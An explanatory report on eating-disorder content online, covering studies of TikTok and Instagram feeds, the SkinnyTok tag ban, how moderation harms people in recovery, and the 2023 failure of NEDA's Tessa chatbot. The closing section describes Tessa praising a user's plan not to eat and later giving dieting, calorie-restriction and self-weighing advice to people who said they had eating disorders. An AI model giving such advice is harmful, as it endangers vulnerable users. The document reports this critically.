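The best data on real feeds come from users who gave researchers their TikTok records. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without, about 11,000 each on average. The people with eating disorders received more videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and more that were openly pro-eating-disorder. They were only slightly more likely to click "like" on dieting videos but much more likely to be shown them. Likes therefore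 cannot explain most of the difference, and watch time is a plausible explanation.

The participants with eating disorders were already ill, so the comparison does not show that TikTok made them ill. In their later review, Griffiths and colleagues report that young women in experiments felt less satisfied with their bodies soon after watching such videos. The few long-term studies have not settled whether TikTok makes eating disorders worse. The same process can also deliver helpful videos. Researchers who interviewed 31 UK adults with current or past eating disorders heard about both harmful and helpful videos, according to Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*.

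Recommendation also weakens the case for relying on search bans. Gerrard's new accounts received suggestions without any search for banned words, and TikTok users do not have to search for anything.

### Meta's internal research

Researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, warned in March 2020 that Instagram's Explore page could send users deep into harmful content, according to internal research quoted in an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021).

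In October 2025, Reuters described a later internal Meta study that measured what teenagers saw on Instagram. Deccan Chronicle reprinted the report as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then examined samples of the posts these teenagers had seen over three months.

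Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of the posts were what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. The category was much broader than pro-ana content. It covered posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, passed judgement on body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Many were presumably swimwear photographs that a moderator would have no reason to delete.

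Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish whether the posts caused the teenagers' unhappiness. Seeing the posts may have made teenagers unhappy with their bodies, or teenagers who were already unhappy may have looked for such posts or lingered over them. The two effects could also reinforce each other. The teenagers who felt worst saw about three times as much of this content as their peers. A Meta spokesperson said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its products safer.

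Meta also found that its existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that it thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The company had designed the tools to find posts that broke its rules, and these posts mostly did not. Deletion can therefore do little about this material. For content that is harmless to most people but harmful in large amounts, limiting recommendations makes more sense than deleting individual posts.

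### What test accounts can show

Outsiders usually cannot see inside a recommendation system, so campaign groups create accounts for imaginary teenagers and record what appears. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened TikTok accounts for fictional 13-year-olds. TikTok recommended 12 times as many self-harm and suicide videos to "vulnerable" accounts, whose usernames included a phrase about losing weight, as to standard accounts.

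The sample was tiny, with two new accounts in each of only four countries, according to the group's announcement, *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* (2022). The Star's *TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide* (2022) reports that the researchers also liked videos about self-harm and eating disorders. The test therefore shows how the system can respond to someone who keeps showing interest, but not what an average 13-year-old sees. The comparison between the two kinds of account is more informative than the totals, though the 12-fold difference concerns self-harm and suicide rather than eating disorders.

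CCDH ran a similar test in 2026, this time posing as 13-year-old boys. Researchers used six accounts in the US, the UK and Ireland and collected 6,781 recommended posts, according to Faisal (2026) in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes*. They paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts contained material that broke TikTok's rules, including extreme diets, according to CCDH's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*.

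That figure rests on the campaigners' own reading of the rules. The widely quoted "eight minutes" before harmful content about appearance showed up comes from just one of the six accounts. Still, if a quarter of the recommendations really did break the rules, chance is unlikely to explain the result. The method would be more persuasive if researchers ran many more accounts, left some without any signs of interest, and had independent raters judge the videos without knowing which account received them.

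### The SkinnyTok ban

In June 2025, after pressure from European regulators, TikTok banned the SkinnyTok tag, which users had attached to videos glorifying extreme thinness. Khatsenkova (2025) reports in *France forces TikTok to ban #SkinnyTok but harmful content still persists* that the tag had more than half a million posts. Charlyne Buiges, a French nurse who specialises in eating disorders, had started a petition against the tag. France's digital minister called the ban "a first collective victory".

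TikTok itself said it had "blocked search results" for the tag, according to The Star's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after European regulators raise concerns* (2025). The company did not say that it had deleted the half a million posts or stopped recommending them.

Ella Marouani, a 22-year-old nursing student who had had an eating disorder, told Khatsenkova that a few SkinnyTok videos had appeared "in my algorithm". A search ban would not have kept them out of her feed. She had also reported problematic videos to TikTok, which told her each time that they did not break its rules.

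Khatsenkova found that similar posts were still easy to locate under altered or misspelled tags. A year later, Kurier's *SkinnyTok* (2026) reported that the trend was spreading further on social media. The ban did not end the trend, but neither article gives view counts from before and after it, so they don't show whether the ban reduced the posts' audience or increased it through publicity.

European officials have since paid more attention to TikTok's design. A French parliamentary inquiry in 2025 called for more transparent algorithms and stricter enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). In February 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its addictive features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. It called for design changes, according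 to Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026). Such changes could reach people who never search for a tag, although the Commission was concerned with compulsive use in general, not eating disorders specifically.

### What would settle the question

To find out whether bans reduce overall exposure, researchers would need to measure what people see rather than what remains online. They would also need to measure committed members' exposure separately from everyone else's, because a ban could affect the two groups in opposite ways.

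Suppose 1,000 committed members each see 50 harmful posts a day and 100,000 casual users each see one, for a total of 150,000 views. If a ban halves the casual views but drives the members into a closed group where they each see 60 posts a day, the total falls by more than a quarter, to 110,000, but the people at greatest risk see more. Casilli and colleagues could therefore be right about the committed members even if supporters of the ban are right about the public.

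The most useful study would recruit many people before a ban, some with eating disorders and some with no previous interest in the content. Participants would share records from all the apps they use, as those in the 2024 TikTok study did for one app, so researchers could see whether views lost on one platform reappeared on another. Regular symptom questionnaires would show whether changes in exposure affected their health. Private groups and participants who drop out would remain a problem, particularly if the sickest people were the least willing to share their records.

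Something else might change at the same time as a ban, making the ban's effect hard to isolate. To address this, platforms could introduce a restriction to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and compare users who already have it with those who don't yet. They could also test search bans and limits on recommendations separately to see how much each contributes.

Such experiments raise a serious ethical problem when a company already has good reason to think that a restriction protects people. In August 2026, US senators questioned TikTok about an experiment that reportedly withheld a safety feature of its algorithm. Bell (2026), in *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*, reported that a teenager who died by suicide was said to have been part of the test. Companies can avoid withholding a known protection by comparing two versions of it, or by studying a gradual release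 when they cannot give it to everyone at once. Independent researchers would need access to the results, including any that showed people moving to another platform.

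## How moderation affects people trying to recover

A restriction that keeps pro-ana posts away from most people can still do harm if it also deletes posts by people who are recovering. Over-removal, which means deleting harmless posts such as recovery stories, is hard to avoid because these stories have much in common with the posts that platforms want to remove.

### Why recovery posts look like pro-ana posts

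Recovery posts share much of their wording with pro-ana posts. *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery* (Branley and Covey, 2017) compared posts on Twitter and Tumblr and found that recovery posts mixed progress with continuing worries about the writer's body. Across both platforms combined, extreme pro-ana posts were less common than posts that favoured recovery or criticised pro-ana. A filter that deleted posts based on their subject, without considering whether they promoted eating disorders, would therefore remove mostly harmless material.

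Pictures are also hard to moderate. Before-and-after photographs usually advertise a diet and show the thinner body second. *Diagnosis as Subculture*, a study of Instagram users recovering from orthorexia (an unhealthy fixation on eating "healthily"), describes how recovery communities reverse the order to celebrate regained weight. Someone recovering from anorexia may post a picture of themselves visibly emaciated next to one taken after they regained weight. Software that detects very thin bodies could flag the first picture, and a reader who is still ill might treat it as thinspiration.

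Pro-recovery and pro-anorexia users also share tags. *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* (Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues, 2012) found that 6.6% of the pro-recovery users it studied on the photo-sharing site Flickr had tagged pictures with "thinspiration" or a variation of it, compared with 36.8% of the pro-anorexia users. The tag "pro-anorexia" was slightly more common among recovery users, at 2.4% against 1.7%, but these percentages represent only four or five people in each group. The researchers suggest that recovery users chose such tags deliberately, so that people searching for thinspiration would find their pictures instead. A ban on searching for "thinspiration" would hide those pictures too.

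Automated detectors trained on examples have the same difficulty. Feldman's model labelled 128 of 447 posts (29%) from pro-recovery Reddit forums as pro-eating-disorder. His training data may partly explain this. Some of his recovery examples came from Twitter tags about self-love and body positivity, and those tweets were probably more cheerful than a forum post by someone struggling to finish a meal. But some of the 128 posts may really have been harmful. *Users’ perceptions of how an unmoderated eating disorder community may benefit or harm their recovery* (2022), by Jones and colleagues, notes that researchers have judged some "recovery" posts on Reddit and TikTok to be pro-eating-disorder.

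### People move between illness and recovery

The same person often writes or reads both pro-eating-disorder and recovery posts. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* cites a Stanford survey of patients aged 10 to 22 with eating disorders, in which 35.5% had visited pro-eating-disorder sites and 25% had visited both kinds of site. About seven in ten visitors to the harmful sites had also looked at recovery sites. The harmful sites were still dangerous for people interested in recovery, since 96% of visitors said they had learned new harmful techniques there.

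Georgia Tech's *ED Stories*, a website for people in recovery, draws on more than 12,000 posts from 17 Tumblr blogs. Over time, the bloggers shifted from writing about disordered eating to writing about recovery, and breaks in posting often came at the turning points. Seventeen blogs are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate the risk that moderators will close an account because of its old posts just as its owner is starting to recover.

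The best-known attempt to measure recovery on a social network is *Recovery amid pro-anorexia* (2016), by Chancellor, Mitra and De Choudhury. They looked for signs of recovery in the posts of about 10,000 Tumblr users who identified themselves with anorexia. They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long it takes for something to happen to a group of patients. The method can include people who had shown no sign of recovery when the data ended, without assuming they never will. They estimated that only half of the users would show signs of recovery after four years.

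That is not a clinical recovery rate, because people can write hopefully about recovery while still very ill, or recover without ever mentioning it. Survival analysis also normally assumes that people who drop out have the same prospects as those who stay, but Tumblr users may have left because they were better, because they were too ill to post, or because the site had deleted their blog.

The researchers also used what people posted and how they took part on the site to predict who would recover. Such predictions might help a platform find people who need support, but they are a poor guide to what it should delete. If people who write less about food are more likely to recover, for example, that may be because they are already improving. In that case, making others write less about food would not help them.

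For moderation, the slow pace of recovery matters more than the exact figure. If recovery takes years, many accounts will contain both pro-ana and recovery posts for much of that time, so a rule that classifies each account as one or the other will often remove some posts wrongly.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a platform has 10,000 posts, of which 500 promote eating disorders, 2,000 are about recovery and 7,500 are about neither. Its filter catches most of the harmful posts and rarely flags unrelated ones, but it sometimes mistakes recovery posts for harmful ones.

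| Kind of post (invented figures) | Posts | Share the filter removes | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes an eating disorder | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| About recovery | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Neither | 7,500 | 1% | 75 |

The filter removes 825 posts, of which 375 (45%) are harmless. Four in five of these harmless posts are recovery posts. As with the Tumblr detector, overall accuracy would hide the problem, since the filter classifies about 96% of all posts correctly.

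Mistaken removals add up for people who post often. If each recovery post has a 15% chance of removal, someone who writes 20 of them has a 96% chance of losing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, they would not be. A filter would probably delete one person's posts repeatedly because of how they write or look, and leave another person's alone. That would be worse for the person whose posts are deleted, particularly on a platform that closes accounts after repeated violations.

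### What people lose when a platform removes their posts

Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020), in *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderation. The participants, 17 women and three men aged 18 to 57, included members of pro-eating-disorder, recovery and diet communities. Some were in recovery, others were relapsing, and others had grown used to living with the illness. The researchers had also spent two years following how people discussed mental illness, first on Instagram and later on Reddit and Tumblr.

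One participant, referred to as Grace, used Instagram to post about trying to be healthy and regain weight. Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin, and she said this left her feeling "unworthy to be seen". She was posting about recovery, but she still looked ill, as people in early recovery from anorexia often do.

Other participants lost a record of their own lives. Andrea used to post her intrusive thoughts, and she reread them when she began to recover. She could see from the old posts that the thoughts had become much less frequent, which was hard to notice from day to day. Most participants had not saved copies of their posts, so a deletion was permanent. A moderator may think that a post full of obsessive thoughts about weight should be removed.

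They also lost sources of support. Dani had a few contacts on Tumblr who reminded her that she was not alone, and when Tumblr deleted her blog, she became depressed because she had nobody to talk to. Andrea missed the archive of r/proED, a forum Reddit closed in 2018, where members had posted advice on getting through a hard day. After the forum closed, one former member who had been trying to recover wrote about an urge to return to old symptoms.

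Several participants felt they had lost control over what they could say. Dani still read posts about eating disorders from a new account but seldom replied, because she feared someone would "find a reason to make me disappear". Appeals rarely helped. Grace was the only participant who got her Instagram account back, on the condition that she delete the offending posts and stop posting as she had before. Marie felt insulted when a diet-tracking app closed an account she had used for nearly ten years and gave her the number of NEDA's helpline. To her, the message was "Now please go away". A chatbot user who is refused help and given a helpline number might well feel the same.

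Moderation can also make a community harder to find without removing any posts. Reddit quarantines some forums, showing visitors a warning and leaving the forums out of search results and general feeds. Morgan had revived an eating disorder forum until hundreds of people were joining every few weeks. After Reddit quarantined it, new subscriptions and activity slowed to a halt, and members felt "under watch".

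These interviews are good evidence of the kinds of harm that moderation can do, but not of how common those harms are. Everyone in the study had been through a removal, and people with a grievance were probably more willing to talk about it. The researchers also took a side, naming the banned Reddit forums "as a form of activism". They did not interview people whom the same removals had protected from harmful posts, and those people could hardly know which posts they had missed.

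Some participants' accounts suggest that moderation partly worked. Christy stopped posting thinspiration because she was afraid of a ban, but she kept saving it for herself. Sasha opened a new Instagram account as soon as the old one was gone, but posted less intense material there. Feuston and colleagues describe this as self-censorship. Neither woman said that it made her less ill, but other people presumably saw less thinspiration as a result. One Tumblr blogger felt guilty that the way she expressed herself might harm someone younger.

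### When recovery users comment on pro-ana photographs

People recovering from eating disorders might be able to help those who are still ill if both groups use the same sites. On Flickr, users could usually comment on anyone's public pictures. Yom-Tov and colleagues examined public data from February 2012 on 319 pro-anorexia users and 172 pro-recovery users. Five researchers had classified the users by the attitude expressed in their content. Most comments stayed within each group, but pro-recovery users did sometimes comment on pro-anorexia photographs.

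Yom-Tov and colleagues looked at whether pro-anorexia users who received comments from other users then stopped posting anorexia-related pictures for at least three months while continuing to post others. They stopped in 46% of cases after comments from recovery users, compared with 61% after comments from other pro-anorexia users. They also took longer to stop after comments from recovery users, an average of 329 days instead of 225. The researchers concluded that the recovery users' comments were counterproductive, perhaps because they made people who already felt isolated feel more so.

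The comments may have had little effect on how long people kept posting. Recovery users chose where to comment and may well have picked the most active or extreme accounts, whose owners were the least likely to stop anyway. Someone who keeps posting for longer also has more time to attract comments from outside the group. Flickr users could also delete comments they disliked, so the least welcome ones may be missing from the data.

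In a second analysis in the same study, comments from recovery users in the previous 30 days were associated with more pro-anorexia pictures, but comments over a user's whole history were associated with fewer. If the first association is taken to show that the comments entrench people, the second should count as evidence that the comments eventually help.

It is also unclear why users stopped posting about anorexia, because the researchers had no information about anyone's health. Recovery users stopped more often after comments from other recovery users (71%) than after comments from pro-anorexia users (61%). They may have recovered and had nothing more to say, or they may have become discouraged. The study is a reason not to send volunteers to argue under people's photographs, at least without testing the idea first. It is much weaker evidence for keeping the two groups apart.

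### Moderated peer-support forums

Recovery forums let people talk to others who have been ill, without uninvited criticism from strangers. According to *Users’ perceptions of how an unmoderated eating disorder community may benefit or harm their recovery*, the few studies of moderated forums have found that members feel less alone, feel safe expressing their thoughts, and make friends.

*User Experiences of and Preferences for Self-Guided Digital Interventions* (2025), a review of research on online treatment programmes, found that people with eating disorders highly valued peer support, and in one study they valued it more than professional support. But many worried that members would share harmful thoughts or encourage each other's illness. In a study of four people, three said that contact with peers could be unhelpful or even dangerous if people misused it.

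The more substantial recent evidence is about mental health in general. *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health* (2025), based on work with seven forums, a survey of 791 people and interviews with 52, found that the effects were largely positive, and that ease of navigation, well-trained moderators and users feeling safe to post all mattered. Surveys like this tend to miss people who had a bad experience and left. Trials have been less encouraging. *Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer Support Forums* (2024) reports that some digital programmes that included forums improved mood or compassion in trials, while others had no significant effect on wellbeing.

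Eating disorder forums have an extra problem because members can compare their bodies and eating. Jones and colleagues cite a study of Facebook users in which encouragement from peers was associated with fewer symptoms and comparison with more. This suggests that moderators should pay most attention to posts that invite comparison, such as those with body measurements, and be more relaxed about posts in which someone simply says they are struggling.

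### Alternatives to removal

Platforms can offer help without deleting anything, as Instagram did with the support links that Georgia Tech described. It is unknown whether such links lead more people into treatment, and Marie's reaction to the helpline shows that some people feel dismissed by them, at least when they come with a ban. *Promoting Connection*, a paper published by Facebook's research division, proposes messages that acknowledge a person's suffering and emotions rather than focus on their eating. This seems sensible, but the paper does not test whether the messages help.

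Platforms could compare different help pages in a randomised trial. Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements*, ran one in which they used Bing's advertising system to show adverts to people searching for pro-ana content. They measured how people searched afterwards, but someone can change their searches without any change in their illness. Anyone testing help pages should also ask people about their symptoms and whether they sought treatment.

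Warnings have slightly more evidence behind them. Yom-Tov's Flickr paper cites a study in which a warning shown before people opened pro-ana sites reduced exposure to them. But Branley and Covey point out that generic warnings on searches also appear to people looking for recovery content. Someone looking for encouragement to recover may then get the same message as someone looking for thinspiration.

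Warnings that members write themselves can be more precise. Rose, who was in recovery when Feuston and colleagues interviewed her, belonged to a Twitter community whose members labelled posts about food or weight so that others could scroll past. She said this let her take part safely. The same labels could also attract people who want to see such posts, and one person's experience can't show which effect is larger.

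Human moderators who have had an eating disorder might recognise a recovery selfie that software would delete. In the invented example, suppose the platform sends the 825 flagged posts to such moderators, who restore 80% of the harmless ones but also 10% of the harmful ones. The platform would then remove 405 harmful posts and 75 harmless ones, and the share of removed posts that were harmless would fall from 45% to 16%. But 95 harmful posts would stay up instead of 50.

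No study seems to have compared moderators who have had an eating disorder with those who have not, so the advantage of personal experience is plausible but unproven. Regularly reading pro-ana posts could also contribute to a relapse in moderators who have had an eating disorder. Some smaller forums reduce the load on moderators by giving different topics their own sections and relying on members to point out misplaced posts. Marie said that when this kind of moderation works, it "makes you feel safe".

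If platforms only reduced recommendations, people in recovery would keep their old posts and friends. The disadvantage is that reducing a community's reach can also cut off people who might have found support there, as happened when Morgan's forum was quarantined.

Feeds can also help people recover. *The Association of Social Media Use and Eating Behaviour* (2024) reports interviews with seven Belgian adolescents with anorexia. Their feeds showed them more of whatever they looked for, including diets and exercise, but for some of them, following accounts about recovery was part of getting better. A platform that recommended fewer posts of any kind about eating disorders would also show people less from those accounts.

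The same article cites an experiment in which people who gave up social media for a week had fewer eating disorder symptoms than a control group. This supports the idea that less exposure helps, but giving up social media is a much bigger change than seeing a different mix of posts, and apparently no trial has tested reduced recommendation among people in recovery. To keep recovery accounts in the feed, a platform would still have to distinguish them from pro-ana ones. It would still make mistakes, but they would do less damage than wrongful deletions. If Instagram had only stopped recommending Grace's selfie, fewer strangers would have seen it, but her friends could still have found it on her profile.

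## How the Tessa chatbot came to give weight-loss advice

In May 2023, Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the charity NEDA, gave dieting tips to people who had asked it about eating disorders. This harmful material came from the charity's own chatbot, unlike the user-written material that social networks moderate. Tessa began as a scripted course that researchers wrote and tested in a randomised trial. By the time it gave the tips, its software, its users and its role at NEDA had changed.

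### A scripted course on a company's platform

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online prevention programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Student Bodies worked better when a human moderator gave users feedback and encouragement. But according to The Hospitalist (2022), moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, which made the programme too expensive to offer to everyone at risk. NEDA provided funding in 2018, and a team that the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped to lead set out to test whether a chatbot could do some of the moderator's work.

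Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting course, Body Positive, in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. It had an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as the thin ideal, advertising, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. Women took the course with Tessa, a rule-based chatbot, by text message or Facebook Messenger, ideally having two conversations a week.

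The researchers wrote the course, but Tessa ran on the platform of X2AI, a mental health chatbot company later renamed Cass. The platform came with functions shared with X2AI's other chatbots, such as detecting signs of a suicidal crisis and responding to swearing. It also used AI to classify users' messages as positive, negative or unclear, so that Tessa could pick a suitable reply. Chan and colleagues therefore called Tessa a "hybrid model". The researchers could edit the script themselves but needed the company's engineers for deeper changes, so part of Tessa's behaviour was outside their control from the start.

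### What the trial tested

In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa (352) or join a waiting list (348). They followed the women, whose average age was 21, for six months.

| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Larger fall with Tessa (0.20) | Larger fall with Tessa (0.19) |
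| Acceptance of thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | Larger fall with Tessa (0.29) | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of not developing an eating disorder | 2.37 times higher with Tessa | 2.13 times higher with Tessa |

The first and third rows show effect sizes in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is small by the usual convention. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average Tessa user would have improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list did, compared with 50% if Tessa had had no effect.

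The last row matters most for prevention, but it compares odds, so it does not mean that Tessa users were twice as likely to stay well. If 80% of the waiting list had stayed well, the odds would be four to one. Multiplying those odds by 2.13 gives about 8.5 to one, or nearly 90%, which would still be a very good result for a cheap text-message course. But staying well was a secondary outcome, and the plausible values for the multiplier at six months ranged widely, from 1.26 to 3.59.

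Dropout makes all these results less certain. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 41 trials of mental health chatbots and found that about 22% of chatbot users dropped out on average. The Tessa trial was one of six in which more than half dropped out. If the women who left were those whom Tessa had annoyed or upset, the answers of those who remained would make Tessa look better than it was. Statistical methods can partly correct for missing answers, but they rely on assumptions about the people who left.

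The waiting list was also a weak comparison. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's board, told The Hospitalist that the design was "very preliminary" because it compared Tessa with nothing rather than with another treatment. Some of the benefit may have come from receiving regular messages of any kind.

The trial also could not show how Tessa would affect someone who was already ill, because the team was studying prevention and screened out women who appeared to have an eating disorder, even a subclinical one. A course that helps a worried student question the thin ideal might not help a person with anorexia and might even harm them.

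It is unclear how strictly NEDA kept to that limit. Shortly before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told The Hospitalist that NEDA would offer Tessa to people at high risk and to those who screened positive for an eating disorder. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) says NEDA offered it only to people at risk. Either way, journalists and people with a history of eating disorders could open it in 2023.

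NEDA later overstated the evidence. In Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*, a spokesperson says that 700 women tested Tessa between November 2021 and 2023, and that 375 of them rated it 100% helpful. That rating cannot come from the published trial, which assigned 352 women to Tessa and whose results appeared in December 2021, though it may come from another evaluation.

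### The warning in the transcripts

Chan and colleagues published their study in January 2022, a month before NEDA launched Tessa. It showed that the chatbot could go wrong even when people had written all its replies. Seven reviewers read Tessa's conversations with 2,409 people, who wrote more than 52,000 comments between September 2019 and May 2020, and looked for technical faults and replies that seemed inappropriate.

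The most common problem was that Tessa could not respond sensibly to unexpected answers. The researchers had written cheerful replies to keep users going, and Tessa sent them almost regardless of what the user said. When Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, one wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user recalled feeling best about their body when underweight, and Tessa called it "awesome" that they could remember such a moment. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, a third user proposed not eating at all, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work.

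Tessa also raised false alarms. One user wrote that negative conversations about bodies were only "hurting myself", meaning she should let them pass. The phrase set off the platform's crisis function, which asked about suicidal thoughts and then kept her in a loop until she gave up. The plan not to eat presumably contained none of its keywords.

The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and added gentler replies for people who sounded unhappy. They also switched off the platform functions that the course did not need. From March 2020 onwards, they found only a few minor errors in another 26,305 lines of user comments. The team made this judgement itself, and reviewers had no written criteria for what counted as an error.

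Some of the repairs hid the problem without solving it. After the change, if a user said they planned not to eat, Tessa would have thanked them for thinking about the question. It no longer praised the plan but still ignored it, as Chan and colleagues acknowledged. An earlier version of their abstract also reported no evidence that reducing inappropriate replies improved users' outcomes, so they had little reason to assume that smoother conversations were more effective.

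Changes to one part of Tessa could break another, and this was the finding most relevant to the events of 2023. In January 2020, the team added a reminder for users who had not entered a study number, and people then could not stop the messages. Chan and colleagues recommended that developers record every change and keep reviewing transcripts even after a chatbot is "finalized".

### From launch to takedown

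NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added generative AI, which composes new answers, to its chatbots, including Tessa. NEDA says nobody told it about the change.

The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating disorder charity in Massachusetts. She had asked Tessa for help, and it advised her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones. NEDA passed her screenshots on, and the wording soon disappeared, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Health advice often sorts foods into good and bad, but this resembles the food rules that people with eating disorders often struggle to give up.

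Meanwhile, NEDA's human helpline was under strain. Nearly 70,000 people had used it in the previous year, and contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic. Paid staff supervised volunteers who had no crisis training, although many callers were suicidal or described abuse. NEDA could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies could take 6 to 11 days. These figures come from an NPR investigation carried in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

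Four helpline workers had decided to unionise, asking for adequate staffing, training and opportunities for promotion. They won their election on 17 March 2023, and the result became official on 27 March. On 31 March, NEDA told the helpline staff that it would lay them off and close the service. The chair of its board described a "transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June, and Vice reports that NEDA asked volunteers to test the chatbot.

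The workers called this union busting. NEDA denied any connection, citing the long waits, rising insurance costs and its legal liability for callers in crisis. It also told the Wall Street Journal that the decision followed a three-year board review. The review and the union could both have influenced the timing.

NPR broke the story on 24 May. NEDA replied that Tessa was a separate programme and not a replacement for the helpline, but its messages in March had linked the two. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, told volunteers in a message that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, and named Tessa as the resource people would use. Tessa, a course designed for women at risk, was now likely to attract people who would previously have called the helpline, including some who were very ill.

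Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from a childhood eating disorder, tried Tessa a few days after hearing the news. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it mentioned healthy eating habits. When she asked for details, it told her how to lose weight, including by restricting and tracking her food and weighing herself often. She said Tessa kept giving this advice after she told it that she had an eating disorder, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*.

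Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, then asked Tessa many of the questions her patients ask. She also received weight-loss tips instead of guidance on recovery, as Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports. Her test makes it unlikely that Maxwell's results came from a one-off glitch or a trick question.

NEDA at first publicly denied Maxwell's account. Sarah Chase, its head of communications, commented on Maxwell's post that it was "a flat out lie". Chase had previously told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script", so she may have thought Maxwell was making it up. After Maxwell sent screenshots, Chase apologised and deleted her comments. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

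NEDA announced that the "current version" of Tessa may have given harmful information (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Thompson told Gizmodo that NEDA needed to understand and fix a "bug".

Nobody outside NEDA and Cass knows how many people received similar advice. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports that people exchanged about 25,000 messages with Tessa over the holiday weekend at the end of May. Cass judged that about 25 of these, or one in a thousand, contained unhealthy advice. That rate may understate how common the problem was among people at risk, because the total includes everything users typed, as well as greetings and routine replies. Neither organisation published the more useful figure, which is the share of people asking about food or weight who received diet tips.

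Many people went to the site that weekend to test Tessa and deliberately asked about weight loss, so ordinary users may have seen such answers less often. Thompson also told the newspaper that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to NEDA. Ostroff's screenshots from October 2022 contradict this.

### How answers got past the script

In the version that Chan and colleagues reviewed, Tessa responded to questions outside the course by saying that it did not know and asking the user to return to its previous message. Users found this frustrating, but it prevented Tessa from giving advice that nobody had checked.

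The upgrade removed that limit. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, told Michigan Public that the "systems upgrade" included an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature could draw on new data and compose a reply, so a user who asked for more detail about healthy eating could now get a specific answer instead of an apology. Cass has not published enough detail to show how Tessa chose between the script and the new feature, or which model it used.

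Rauws said that the data came only from authoritative sources and that the generated answers carried disclaimers. Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider when it gave the weight-loss advice. But ordinary weight-loss advice can harm someone with an eating disorder, so reliable sources don't protect users when the software doesn't take account of who is asking. A disclaimer does not help much either, because the user still has the advice.

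After the upgrade, Tessa was still poor at conversation and could miss plain distress, even as it answered other questions too freely. Shortly before the takedown, reporters from Vice and Gizmodo typed statements such as "I hate my body" and got no response. A helpline volunteer who tested Tessa in the spring received links unrelated to her questions.

Rauws said that the snack advice Ostroff received in 2022 came from text that people had written in advance. If he is right, generative AI did not cause every bad reply, and a chatbot restricted to its script would still have given that advice.

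### Who knew and who agreed

NEDA, Cass and the researchers gave accounts that conflict on several points.

| Disputed point | NEDA | Cass | The researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generative feature | Did not know about it and would not have approved it | Says NEDA's contract covered it | Had designed Tessa without it |
| The 2022 snack advice | Passed on the complaint | Says it was in the prewritten text | Say their team did not write it |
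| An earlier generated error in 2023 | Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant | Says NEDA reported it and Cass fixed it right away | No public account |

The contract would settle some of this, but it is not public. NEDA and Cass could both be telling the truth about it. Software contracts often let a supplier upgrade its product without asking, and such a clause would have allowed Cass to add the feature even if nobody at NEDA realised what the clause permitted. It would also mean that NEDA had agreed to let Cass change a health intervention without its approval. NEDA did not pay for the service, which may have given it less say over the terms.

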